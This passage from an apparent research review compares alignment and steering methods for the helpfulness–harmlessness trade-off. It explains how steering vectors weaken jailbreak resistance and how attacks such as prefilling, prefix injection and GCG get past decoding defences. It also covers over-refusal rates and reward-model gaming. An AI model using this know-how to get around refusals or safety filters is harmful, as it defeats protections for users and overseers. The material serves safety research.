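Even when a good average exists, its proportions may not match the preference weights. Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, found that using the preference weights as the proportions lost up to 24.7% of the attainable utility, their measure of how well a model serves the chosen weights. The best proportions also depend on the prompt, since a risky request and a safe one offer different trade-offs. Their method trains small networks to choose the proportions at each layer from the text so far. On all three tasks, it had the largest hypervolume of the adjustable methods they compared.

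Kong and colleagues also point out that maximising a weighted sum of rewards can miss part of the Pareto front. Suppose a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, a refusal scores 0 and 1, and a cautious partial answer scores 0.45 on both. If the weights sum to 1, the partial answer's weighted sum is always 0.45, while the better of the other two gets at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the partial answer. An alternative rule minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best possible scores. With equal weights, this rule selects the partial answer, because its largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275, compared with 0.5 for the others.

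### Reward-guided decoding on a safety benchmark

Xie and colleagues compared UniARM with four other methods on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of provocative questions with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They ran each method on Alpaca-7B at eleven preference weights and scored the replies with two reward models. Besides hypervolume, they report the mean inner product, which is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by its preference weight, averaged over all the settings. A higher value means the replies score higher on whichever reward the operator asked for.

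| Method | What the developer trains | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | Two language models | 68.54 | 1.61 |
| MOD | Two language models | 88.73 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | Two reward models | 97.68 | 1.78 |
| PARM | One reward model | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | One reward model | 129.16 | 3.58 |

The order of the first four methods looks reliable. Lin and colleagues had already tested them in nearly the same set-up, with a higher limit on reply length, and found the same order and hypervolumes within about 4% of these. The mean inner product is less stable, since GenARM's was 0.80 in their test and 1.78 in the later one.

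The same 7-billion-parameter reward models can also guide a frozen 65-billion-parameter model. In that setting, hypervolume was 111.72 for GenARM, 120.85 for PARM and 131.81 for UniARM. Using the larger model raised GenARM's hypervolume by 14 points and UniARM's by less than 3, and UniARM's lead over PARM fell from 18.5% to 9.1%. MOD and Rewarded Soups would have required training two models of the larger size. Lin and colleagues tested a version of MOD that guides the large model with two small ones. It scored 96.57, compared with 114.76 for GenARM and 121.73 for PARM in the same test.

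PARM's advantage over GenARM also depends on the set-up. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it was 6% when the methods guided the 65-billion-parameter model, 14% on Alpaca-7B, and 85% when reward models with 1.1 billion parameters guided a 7-billion-parameter chat model on three objectives.

Two features of the comparison favour UniARM. Its adapter and PARM's were trained on the data twice, while the other methods' adapters were trained on it once. Xie and colleagues also labelled UniARM's training pairs with reward models, apparently the same ones that scored the test replies, so some of UniARM's lead could come from learning to produce replies that those particular models score highly.

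### One model that reads its setting from the prompt

*Which Preferences to Train On?* compares MAESTRO with other methods that train the language model itself. All of them started from Llama 2 7B. One of the baselines, Bone Soups, is a variant of Rewarded Soups that trains each model on a lopsided blend, such as 70% of one reward and 30% of the other, before averaging. These are the results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions:

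| Method | Hypervolume | Weighted reward at the worst setting | Training cost (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.790 | 0.293 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | 9.475 | 0.407 | At least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.603 | 0.024 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 7.717 | 0.315 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 10.590 | 0.760 | 8.95 |

The hypervolumes are averages over five runs. MAESTRO's score varied by about 0.2 between runs, so its lead of 1.1 over Bone Soups is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead was larger on humour and helpfulness (8.867 against 6.976), but the two nearly tied on a summarisation task.

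MORLHF appears only in the plots, where MAESTRO matches or exceeds it. Training MORLHF's eleven models took 101.94 GPU hours, or about nine hours each, so MAESTRO covered the whole range in roughly the GPU time MORLHF needed for one setting. A model trained for exactly the requested balance should be hard to beat, so the MORLHF models had probably not reached their optimum. MAESTRO also had the advantage of a prompt that describes each objective. When *Which Preferences to Train On?* tested MAESTRO without those descriptions, its front covered less of the extremes.

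The saving in training time applies only when a developer can train the model. With a 65-billion-parameter model, a developer may be able to afford to train only a small reward model, which makes every reply slower.

The researchers then rescored the same replies with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context fell far behind the methods trained by reinforcement learning. Rewards-in-Context learns to reproduce the scores of particular reward models, so its replies may score well with those models without being better by any other standard. Nobody has reported this check for UniARM's results in the table above, although its training labels create a similar risk.

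On a second dataset, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, the needless refusals described earlier worsened every method's front on both objectives at settings that favoured harmlessness. The researchers consider BeaverTails the cleaner test because its prompts are truly harmful, so refusing them is correct. But their question about which animals a person can hunt for fun came from BeaverTails, so over-refusal occurs there too.

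### Why the two comparisons cannot be combined

The UniARM comparison includes no language model that takes its setting from the prompt, and the MAESTRO comparison leaves out MOD, reward-guided decoding and activation steering. Rewarded Soups is the only method in both. UniARM's hypervolume was 88% higher than that of Rewarded Soups and MAESTRO's was 20% higher, but these margins come from separate comparisons and don't show that UniARM is the better method.

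One reason is that the two versions of Rewarded Soups differ. Xie and colleagues built theirs from Alpaca-7B with DPO, while the MAESTRO team used Llama 2 7B and reinforcement learning. The same percentage lead means less when it is measured against a weaker version.

The reference point also changes the size of a lead. Suppose one method scores 3 on both objectives and another scores 2 on both. Measured from (0, 0), their hypervolumes are 9 and 4, a lead of 125%. Measured from (−10, −10), they are 169 and 144, a lead of 17%. The MAESTRO team placed its reference point slightly below the lowest score that any method received on each objective. Adding one very poor method would therefore shrink every percentage lead. Xie and colleagues don't state their reference point, and Kong and colleagues used −0.1 on each objective.

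Even the order of the methods changes between papers. *One Model for All* (2026) introduces MOC, another single model that follows preference weights, and reports hypervolumes for harmlessness and helpfulness of 10.220 for MOC, 9.257 for Rewards-in-Context, 9.047 for MORLHF and 8.905 for Rewarded Soups. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes Rewards-in-Context as stronger than MORLHF and Rewarded Soups, but Rewards-in-Context came last in the MAESTRO comparison. One paper's ranking is therefore weak evidence of how these methods would rank on another model or dataset.

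*Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) gives some indirect evidence on how MOD compares with a prompt-conditioned model, Rewards-in-Context. It tested a method that combines small expert modules according to the preference weights. The method's front was entirely above MOD's in all seven two-objective tests, but it beat Rewards-in-Context in only five. Rewards-in-Context did slightly better at a few settings for helpfulness and harmlessness, so it probably beat MOD at those settings too. This isn't evidence about the newer reward-guided methods.

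### Does training across the range explain the gains?

UniARM and MAESTRO both train on many different preference weights, while Rewarded Soups, MOD and GenARM train for each objective separately and combine the results afterwards. Training on the blends that operators will later request could explain why UniARM and MAESTRO came first.

Bone Soups gives this idea some support. It trains each model on a blend of objectives instead of a single one, and its hypervolume is 8% higher than that of Rewarded Soups. However, the results are sensitive to the blend. In another test, its Pareto front collapsed when each model gave 60% of the weight to its main objective, as the original paper recommended.

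Other results show that training across the range is not enough by itself. Panacea and MO-ODPO both do it, but in the same set-up Panacea scored below Rewarded Soups and MO-ODPO's behaviour barely changed with the weights. The MAESTRO team had to write its own versions of both methods and tuned their learning rates, so the originals might do better on the models they were designed for.

The tests of simplified versions of PARM and UniARM help to separate the possible causes. In this table, all the figures are hypervolumes on PKU-SafeRLHF with Alpaca-7B:

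| Test by | Reward model | Trained across the range? | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | GenARM | No | 99.34 |
| Lin and colleagues | Panacea's type of adapter | Yes | 101.81 |
| Lin and colleagues | PARM without its shared part | Yes | 104.42 |
| Lin and colleagues | Full PARM | Yes | 113.38 |
| Xie and colleagues | GenARM | No | 97.68 |
| Xie and colleagues | UniARM with rescaling only | Yes | 99.52 |
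| Xie and colleagues | UniARM without its overall-preference loss | Yes | 123.53 |
| Xie and colleagues | Full UniARM | Yes | 129.16 |

With the weakest adapters, training across the range gained only about 2%, which the extra pass through the data might explain. Better adapters brought much larger gains. The rescaling-only version of UniARM could adjust the original model's features but not learn new ones, so it is not a fair test of training across the range.

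The most likely explanation is that training across the range helps when the model has a good way to use the preference weights. To test this, someone would have to train a strong adapter such as UniARM's on each objective separately and combine the results. If that version scored close to 129, the adapter would account for most of the improvement.

### Why a better front may not mean better refusals

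All the fronts so far plot average scores from reward models, which can't be converted into rates of over-refusal or harmful compliance.

Xie and colleagues' examples show that the harmlessness scores track safety only loosely. For a question about vandalising a classroom, one setting of PARM suggested moving the furniture and putting up posters instead, and that reply scored −5.59. One setting of UniARM gave similar advice and scored 17.00. A plain refusal scored 15.69. All three replies were safe, so a count of unsafe replies would treat them alike.

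An average harmlessness score can rank a less safe model above a safer one. Suppose one model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, scoring 15 each, and answers the other ten unsafely, scoring −35 each. Its average is 10. A second model gives safe alternatives to all 100, half scoring 17 and half scoring −5, for an average of 6. The first model scores higher even though it gave ten unsafe replies and the second gave none.

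Hypervolume also has a problem, because it can increase with the range of trade-offs a method covers, even when part of that range is undesirable. With all the weight on helpfulness, UniARM's reply to the classroom question scored 14.38 for helpfulness and −44.25 for harmlessness, compared with 8.31 and −34.50 for PARM's. UniARM gave a fuller answer to a request that the model should decline. Replies like this extend the front and can increase the hypervolume, although few operators would want to offer that setting.

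The choice of prompts also matters. When every test prompt is provocative, the helpfulness score largely measures how fully the model helps with requests it perhaps should refuse, and doesn't show whether the model has begun to refuse ordinary questions. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids part of this problem by using separate prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness and reporting the share of harmless replies alongside the average score. Its method produced a better front than MORLHF and Rewarded Soups, though MORLHF did slightly better when the weights strongly favoured one objective.

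Reward models may also make the two goals appear to conflict more than they do. The MAESTRO team took pairs of replies from a model not yet trained on either reward, and checked whether the helpfulness and harmlessness reward models scored the same reply higher. They did for only 26% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Al Hasan and Biswas, by contrast, found almost no correlation between over-refusal and unsafe replies across 21 models. Both results can be right, because the first compares replies and the second compares models. But a steep trade-off between reward scores could arise partly because one reward model gives higher scores to long, detailed replies and the other to refusals.

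### Where steering fits

Studies of steering usually report rates, so their results can't be plotted on the same axes as those of MAESTRO and UniARM. For example, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measures the attack success rate with a safety classifier, over-refusal on XSTest's safe prompts by matching refusal phrases, and general knowledge with a multiple-choice test. To compare the three methods, a researcher would have to run them on the same base model and measure how often each refuses harmful prompts and safe prompts at every setting.

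*Steering to Say No* (2026) compares steering with a baseline that gives the model a persona. The models take images as well as text, and the aim is to refuse questions outside a chosen subject while still answering those within it. Steering kept over-refusal low across all the models and datasets. With the persona baseline, the model often rejected questions it should have answered in some subjects. Both human and model judges assessed the refusals.

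This is evidence that calibrated steering can be more selective than a simple persona. But refusing by subject is easier than refusing for safety, because off-topic questions rarely resemble on-topic ones. The persona is also probably a weaker baseline than a model trained to follow a setting, since MAESTRO's training made its model respond far more to the weights in its prompt.

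## What fewer refusals cost in resistance to jailbreaks

Goyal and Daumé used five steering methods to reduce over-refusal in four models, then tested the steered models on harmful requests, both plainly worded and disguised by jailbreaks. Steering made jailbreaks more successful in every model, usually with little sign of this in the tests on plainly worded requests.

### Testing steered models with and without jailbreaks

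The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Four of the methods add a vector to the activations but find it in different ways. One is difference-in-means. A linear probe uses the weights of a classifier that separates wanted replies from unwanted ones. A supervised steering vector is trained directly to make the wanted replies more likely, and ReFT-r1 is trained both to separate the replies and to make the wanted ones more likely. The fifth method, partial orthogonalisation, takes an over-refusal direction, subtracts some of its overlap with true refusal, and suppresses what remains.

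Goyal and Daumé fitted each vector on 256 examples. The wanted replies were answers to harmless prompts, including borderline ones that resemble harmful requests, and the unwanted replies were refusals of the borderline ones. In the main experiments they also counted refusals of harmful prompts as wanted, so that the vector would preserve them. They then chose the α that gave the highest value of

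compliance on borderline harmless prompts − compliance on harmful prompts

on a separate validation set. Suppose a model answers 90% of the borderline prompts and 4% of the harmful ones at α = 1, and 95% and 15% at α = 3. The differences are 86 and 80 points, so the rule picks α = 1. All the harmful prompts in this calculation are plainly worded, so the rule ignores any effect on jailbreaks. Partial orthogonalisation has no α, because it removes a direction instead of adding one.

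To measure safety, the team subtracted from 1 the harm score given by Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful text. They first used plain requests from JailbreakBench, then combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreak prompts from a public collection, making 2,500 tests. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the changes that each method caused:

| Method | Hard OR-Bench prompts answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
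|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Difference-in-means | +0.15 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| Linear probe | +0.32 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Supervised steering vector | −0.21 | +0.01 | −0.19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +0.05 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +0.57 | −0.03 | −0.25 |

Only the linear probe significantly reduced safety on plain requests. A developer who looked at just the first two columns would probably choose partial orthogonalisation, which made the model answer nearly all the hard harmless prompts and lowered safety on plain requests by 0.03. But under jailbreaks, it lowered safety from 0.55 to 0.30.

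The supervised vector is a particularly poor tradeoff. It made over-refusal worse on OR-Bench, which the team had not used for fitting, and still reduced resistance to jailbreaks by 0.19. A model can therefore become less resistant to jailbreaks without becoming more helpful.

Tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and fluency did not reveal the loss of resistance to jailbreaks either. Only the supervised vector on Qwen did significant damage, lowering the knowledge score from 0.62 to 0.33 and making the text much less fluent. That combination also had the smallest loss under jailbreaks (0.05), perhaps because a damaged model gives less coherent answers to harmful requests.

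Goyal and Daumé describe the loss in Llama-3.1-8B as a 35% to 55% drop in robustness. Those percentages are relative to the starting score of 0.55, while the absolute loss is 0.19 to 0.30. The two ways of counting give different impressions of the other models too:

| Model | Safety under jailbreaks, unsteered | Absolute change | Relative drop in the paper | Harm score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
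| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | −0.19 to −0.30 | 35–55% | 0.45 → 0.64–0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | −0.05 to −0.18 | 20–30% | 0.40 → 0.45–0.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.92 | −0.08 to −0.15 | 8–16% | 0.08 → 0.16–0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.60 | −0.10 to −0.16 | 17–27% | 0.40 → 0.50–0.56 |

The paper's range for Qwen excludes the supervised vector. Llama-3.2-3B has the smallest relative drop in safety, but its harm score at least doubled, while that of Llama-3.1-8B rose by at most two-thirds. A robust model can therefore lose much of its robustness even when the relative drop in safety is small.

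The same problem occurs with other kinds of steering. Goyal and Daumé also steered models to rely on a supplied text over what they learned in training. Accuracy mostly held when there was no text, but when the text was on the right topic though irrelevant to the question, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell by between 0.21 and 0.25, from 0.46.

### Why disguised requests get through

Goyal and Daumé looked for an explanation by plotting the activations at the last token of each prompt, reduced to two dimensions. Plain harmful requests were separate from harmless ones, but harmful requests with a jailbreak were much closer to the harmless ones. A vector that pushes borderline prompts towards compliance therefore pushes requests with a jailbreak the same way, much like the shift in threshold described earlier.

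Here is an invented example. A model scores each prompt by its projection onto the refusal direction and refuses if the score is above 3. Steering lowers every score by 1:

| Prompt | Score before | Reply before | Score after | Reply after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1 | Answer | 0 | Answer |
| Borderline harmless | 3.5 | Refusal | 2.5 | Answer |
| Disguised harmful | 3.8 | Refusal | 2.8 | Answer |
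| Plain harmful | 6 | Refusal | 5 | Refusal |

Steering makes the model answer the borderline prompt, as the operator wanted, but it also makes the model answer the disguised request. The plain harmful request is still well above the threshold, so a test on such requests shows no change. A shift between 0.5 and 0.8 would have made the model answer only the borderline prompt. But an operator who tests only plain requests cannot find that narrow range, because the model still refuses them at any shift smaller than 3.

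The results for difference-in-means on Llama-3.1-8B allow a rough check of this account, if the harm score is treated as the share of replies that are harmful. The check also assumes that prompts' scores are normally distributed and that steering shifts them all equally. The changes on both sets of borderline prompts and on plain harmful requests each imply a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations. On plain harmful requests, where few prompts are near the threshold, that shift raises harm only from 0.03 to 0.07. Under jailbreaks, where many prompts are near it, the same shift would raise harm from 0.45 to about 0.61. Harm actually rose to 0.73, so an equal shift explains a bit more than half of the increase. For the linear probe, it explains nearly all of the increase, since the jailbreak test implies a shift of 0.8 and the other three tests imply shifts of roughly 0.6 to 0.85.

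Real jailbreaks can be harder to separate from harmless prompts than the one in the example. In *AdaSteer*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured where prompts fall along a refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B, with lower values further from refusal. Three sets of harmless prompts averaged between −41 and −51. For six of seven attacks, the jailbroken requests that the model had answered averaged between −64 and −75. To catch those requests with a threshold on this direction alone, the model would have to refuse most harmless prompts too.

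Zhao and colleagues contrasted harmful and harmless prompts that the model had answered, and found a second direction that did separate jailbroken prompts from harmless ones. Harmless prompts averaged between 6 and 18 along this direction, and jailbroken prompts between −13 and −26. So the model's activations still indicated that a request was harmful even when the model complied. The separation was not clear in Qwen2.5-7B.

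### Steering for something other than refusal

A developer may weaken refusals unintentionally. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered models to write JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read. Their steering vector was the average difference in activations between prompts with and without a request for JSON. In Llama 2 7B, steering raised the share of valid JSON outputs from 61% to 74%, but it also raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%.

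The team built a second vector to make models more compliant, using only harmless instructions paired with complying and refusing replies. They then tried three automated attacks, in which a program revises a harmful request in response to the model's replies. The attackers could neither see nor change the steering. These are the attack success rates for Llama 2 7B:

| Attack | No steering | JSON vector | Compliance vector |
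|---|---|---|---|
| CoP, 400 requests | 77% | 88.75% | 95% |
| PAIR, 50 requests | 10% | 14% | 20% |
| TAP, 50 requests | 20% | 26% | 34% |

With 50 requests, the JSON vector's increases amount to two and three extra successes, which could be chance. The test with 400 requests is much stronger evidence.

The compliance vector also made the model less safe without any attack. In Llama-3-8B it raised harmful compliance from 2% to 38.5%, far more than any method did in Goyal and Daumé's tests. The most likely reason is how each team chose the steering strength. Goyal and Daumé penalised every α that made the model answer harmful prompts, whereas Xiong and colleagues looked for good answers to ordinary questions and a low refusal rate, and applied the vector at nine layers. Steering in a careless deployment could therefore do much more harm than Goyal and Daumé found, though an ordinary safety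 test would reveal it.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, where a model usually commits to refusing or answering. When they compared the next-token predictions of steered and unsteered models, the differences were largest at the start. This would explain why a formatting vector affects refusal, since it makes the reply start as a JSON object instead of with an apology.

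The second piece of evidence is weaker, because two vectors with similar effects on a two-dimensional map of activations had very different effects on refusals. The compliance vector moved 60.8% of harmful prompts into the map's harmless region, and the JSON vector moved 58.2%. But on another set of harmful prompts, the compliance vector cut Llama-3-8B's refusals from 86% to 30%, while the JSON vector cut them only to 83%.

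Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested a wider range of vectors on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Their nine vectors represented traits such as sycophancy, openness and a tendency to hallucinate, and none was designed to affect refusal. To compute each vector, they gave the model multiple-choice questions, once with the answer that shows the trait and once with the opposite answer, and averaged the difference in activations.

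On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. Under two families of simple attack, prefix injection and refusal suppression, some vectors raised it by more than 30 points, and by as much as 57. Other vectors lowered it by up to 50 points. Steering for sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, but steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them less successful, which is hard to predict from the trait's name.

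The angle between the vector and the refusal direction predicts the change in attack success much better. Attack success rose with vectors that pointed away from refusal and fell with vectors that pointed towards it. Under prefix injection, the correlation between cosine similarity and the effect of steering was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no clear relationship under this attack. However, one vector that pointed towards refusal also sharply increased refusals of harmless prompts.

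Checking this angle takes little compute, so an operator could use it as a warning before deployment, but correcting it would not make the vector safe. When Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector along the refusal direction, the average change in attack success shrank by only about 15% to 25% in models with 7 billion parameters or more. They suggest that refusal may depend on more than one direction, or that later layers may rebuild the part that was removed.

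### Can a better vector avoid the loss?

The simplest remedy is to add harmful prompts paired with refusals to the fitting data. Goyal and Daumé tested four of their methods with and without such examples and found little difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, safety under jailbreaks fell by 0.27 to 0.32 without them and by 0.19 to 0.30 with them. Most of the improvement came from the supervised vector, whose loss shrank from 0.32 to 0.19. But its effect on hard OR-Bench prompts also went from a gain of 0.32 to a loss of 0.21, so it no longer reduced needless refusals.

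Xiong and colleagues had better results with a similar mixture in Llama-3-8B. The CoP attack succeeded 73% of the time without steering, 93% with the original compliance vector and 76% with the mixed one. On plain harmful requests, the model complied 4% of the time without steering, 36% with the original vector and 5% with the mixed one. However, the unsteered model refused only 2 of the 100 harmless test prompts, and the mixed vector reduced this to 1. The mixed vector may be safer mostly because it changes the model less. Checking this would require a test on a model with serious over-refusal.

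An operator who has to use one of these five methods should probably start with partial orthogonalisation. It lowered safety under jailbreaks by 0.25 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.12 in Qwen, 0.09 in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.10 in Gemma. In Gemma that was the smallest loss of the five methods, and in Qwen only the supervised vector, which damaged the model, lost less. In Llama-3.1-8B, two other methods lost less, but neither reduced over-refusal nearly as much. In every model, safety on plain requests improved or stayed within 0.03 of its starting value. All four models still lost a significant amount of resistance to jailbreaks, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that removing overlap with a single refusal direction removes only part of the effect.

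A third remedy is to fit the steering on jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé doubt that this would protect against new kinds of attack, but Zhao and colleagues' results with AdaSteer are encouraging. AdaSteer adds two vectors and sets the strength of each from the prompt's position. The first vector pushes the model towards refusing, and is stronger the further the prompt lies from refusal. The second pushes it towards answering, and is stronger the more harmless the prompt looks along the second direction. They tuned these rules on four role-play jailbreaks and a set of borderline harmless prompts, then tested them on seven other attacks. One was also a role-play attack, and the rest came from different families, including automated prompt search, encoded text and less widely used languages.

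| Model | Jailbroken requests refused, before → after | Harmless prompts answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6% → 91.9% | 94.4% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% → 91.7% | 95.0% → 91.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3% → 85.9% | 86.3% → 92.8% |

The paper gives Llama's starting average as 38.1%, but its seven individual figures average 44.6%. AdaSteer both reduced over-refusal and increased resistance to jailbreaks in Llama and Gemma, so the loss that Goyal and Daumé measured can be avoided. The second vector mainly affects helpfulness. Without it, Llama resisted jailbreaks just as well but answered only 74.4% of the harmless prompts. In Qwen, where the second direction separated the prompts poorly, over-refusal got worse.

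Goyal and Daumé's other example of this remedy is AlphaSteer, by Sheng and colleagues, who report that their models resisted 92% to 98% of jailbreak attempts but answered slightly fewer harmless prompts than before.

These results show that steering can transfer from one family of attacks to another. But all seven attacks that Zhao and colleagues used were already public, and an attacker who knows how the steering works could design a prompt that looks harmless along both directions. AdaSteer also sets its own steering strengths, so the tests cover one calibrated configuration and don't show what would happen if an operator turned refusals down further.

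### Do the losses shrink in larger models?

Goyal and Daumé tested nothing larger than 8 billion parameters, and Xiong and colleagues' models were about the same size. Larger models might separate harmful and harmless requests more cleanly, which would leave more room to reduce over-refusal safely. Li and colleagues' results for four sizes of Qwen2.5 point the other way. The table gives the average change in attack success, up or down, in percentage points across all their vectors and strengths:

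| Parameters | No attack | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 7 billion | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| 14 billion | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| 32 billion | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter model was the least affected by steering without an attack, but the most affected under refusal suppression. Under prefix injection, steering affected the 14-billion-parameter model most, so the effect does not simply grow with size, but both larger models changed far more than the smallest. A developer who tested only plain requests could conclude that a larger model tolerates steering better, even though steering affects its resistance to attack more.

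Some of this increase may come from the vectors' lengths. Li and colleagues kept each vector at its original length, so the same multiplier can have a stronger effect in a model with larger activations. The comparison also covers only one model family, and its vectors were for general traits rather than for reducing over-refusal.

All the models in these studies date from 2023 or 2024, and the largest is small by current standards. The results show that steering can weaken resistance to jailbreaks in models like these, but not how much resistance a current leading model would lose. They also don't show whether a model trained to follow a stated setting would lose as much.

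## How stronger refusal settings and trained conditioning hold up under attack

Making a model refuse more readily is an obvious defence against jailbreaks, and several methods now have reported attack success rates close to zero. Most of those rates come from tests against attacks that predate the defence. A low rate can also mean only that the model refuses more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

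### Strengthening the first words of a reply

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observed in *SafeDecoding* that when a jailbreak led the chat model Vicuna-7B to begin its reply with "Sure", words such as "Sorry" were still among its most probable first tokens. A program could therefore restore the refusal by raising the probability of those words.

To find out which tokens to raise, the team trains an expert, a copy of the model fine-tuned on refusals of 36 harmful requests. The model writes these refusals itself, and GPT-4 discards any reply that doesn't refuse. When a prompt arrives, the original and the expert both predict the next token. The program keeps only tokens that both models rank highly, extending the two lists until they share at least five, and gives each token a score:

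P(x) = p_original(x) + α · [p_expert(x) − p_original(x)]

In SafeDecoding, α is the weight on the expert, not a steering coefficient. The formula gives the original model when α is 0 and the expert when α is 1. The default of 3 extrapolates beyond the expert, much as DeRa does when λ is above 1, except that SafeDecoding combines probabilities instead of logits.

Suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.80 and "Sorry" 0.05, while the expert model gives them 0.50 and 0.35. Either model alone would most likely start with "Sure". At α = 3 the scores are 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10 for "Sure" and 0.05 + 0.90 = 0.95 for "Sorry", so the reply starts with "Sorry". "Sorry" overtakes "Sure" once α exceeds 1.25. A high α can also cause over-refusal in the same way, if the expert is slightly more likely than the original to refuse a harmless prompt.

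The program applies this rule only to the first two tokens, and the original model generates the rest alone. Time per token rises by 3% for Llama 2 and 7% for Vicuna.

Xu and colleagues tried six published attacks. On Vicuna, the average attack success rate fell from 83% to 4%, and no attack succeeded more than 9% of the time. On Llama 2, which already resisted most of the attacks, the highest success rate for any attack fell from 32% to 4%. Scores on a chat benchmark dropped by about 1% for Vicuna and 5% for Llama 2.

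These success rates count an attack as failed if the reply contains a refusal phrase, which can overstate the protection from a method that controls only the opening of the reply. Xu and colleagues found that in 31 of 250 replies the model first declined and then agreed. But GPT-4 also rated the replies for harm from 1 to 5, and Vicuna's averages were at least 3.6 without the defence and at most 1.44 with it, so most of the improvement is real.

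The attackers apparently did not know about SafeDecoding. On Vicuna, five of the six attacks had exactly the same results with a filter for odd-looking input as with no defence, which suggests that Xu and colleagues made one set of attack prompts and reused it against every defence. They expect that people may develop new attacks to bypass SafeDecoding, and propose choosing α and the number of protected tokens at random to make this harder.

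### Watching the reply as it unfolds

A model whose refusals depend mainly on how the reply begins tends to continue a harmful answer once it has started one, so a defence that covers two tokens leaves it exposed. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (SSD; Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) addresses this with a small expert model trained to stop even after a harmful beginning. The expert has 1.1 billion parameters and must share the large model's vocabulary.

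The small model drafts three tokens at a time, and the large model checks all three in one pass. This technique, speculative sampling, normally speeds up generation, but Wang and colleagues also use it to detect risk. After every seven tokens, the program computes the match ratio, the share of those tokens that the small model drafted and that were accepted under the combined predictions. The two models mostly agree on harmless requests. Under a jailbreak, the large model tends to comply while the small one tends to refuse, so the ratio falls.

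The initial threshold is 0.6. If five of the seven tokens match, the ratio is 0.71, and the program chooses mainly among tokens that both models rank highly, with a weight of 0.3 on the small model for Llama 2. If only three match, the ratio is 0.43, so the program considers the top ten tokens from either model and raises the small model's weight to 0.8. It can then again choose a refusal that the large model ranked low.

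Wang and colleagues compared SSD with SafeDecoding and with fine-tuning the large model directly. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, where prefilling is an attack that gets past the opening words of the reply and GCG is an automated search for jailbreak prompts:

| Defence | Prefilling success | GCG success | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 20% | 20.0% | 1.00 |
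| SafeDecoding | 34.6% | 0% | 28.4% | 1.03 |
| SSD | 5.8% | 6% | 20.8% | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning | 4.5% | 2% | 29.6% | 1.00 |

SafeDecoding gave no protection against prefilling. It gave none on Vicuna either, where the attack succeeded 68.8% of the time with or without it, compared with 10.3% with SSD. SafeDecoding did better than SSD against other attacks on Vicuna. PAIR, another automated attack, succeeded 80% of the time with no defence, 18% with SSD and 4% with SafeDecoding. Wang and colleagues suspect that SSD did worse here because its small model's conversational style differs too much from Vicuna's.

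The over-refusal rates in the table come from a model judge. Counting refusal phrases instead gives 30.4% for SSD and 65.6% for SafeDecoding. The two methods differ widely for SafeDecoding, probably because it produces replies that open with an apology and then answer the question, as one would expect from a defence that controls two tokens.

SSD shortened the time per token by 8% on Vicuna and 29% on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. But it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on school mathematics problems from 81.8% to 75.2%, though fine-tuning the same model for the same kind of safety lowered it to 10.3%.

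A higher setting may not help against every attack. When the team raised the small model's weight in the ordinary mode from 0.3 to 0.6, GCG's success rate fell from 6% to 2%, but prefilling's success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.2%. Giving the small model more weight makes the combined predictions agree with it more often, which can keep the match ratio high and delay the switch to the stricter mode. These changes are two requests out of 50 and eight out of 330, so they could also be chance.

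The team generated GCG and PAIR prompts separately for each language model and took the other attacks from existing datasets and templates. None of these attacks targeted the match ratio. SSD relies on the two models responding differently to a harmful request, so an attack that works on both would not trigger the stricter mode.

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) intervenes only after the text becomes harmful. The program delays showing the user the latest 40 tokens of the reply, and a classifier called a guard model checks the text after every 20. If the classifier finds a problem, the program deletes the delayed tokens and writes new ones, up to five times. In the version that worked best, the model first writes a short criticism of its draft. This criticism becomes part of the reply and influences what follows.

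In one example, a user asked how to make a walkway slippery. The reply began with a suggestion to sprinkle water, then switched to an apology and instructions for making a walkway less slippery.

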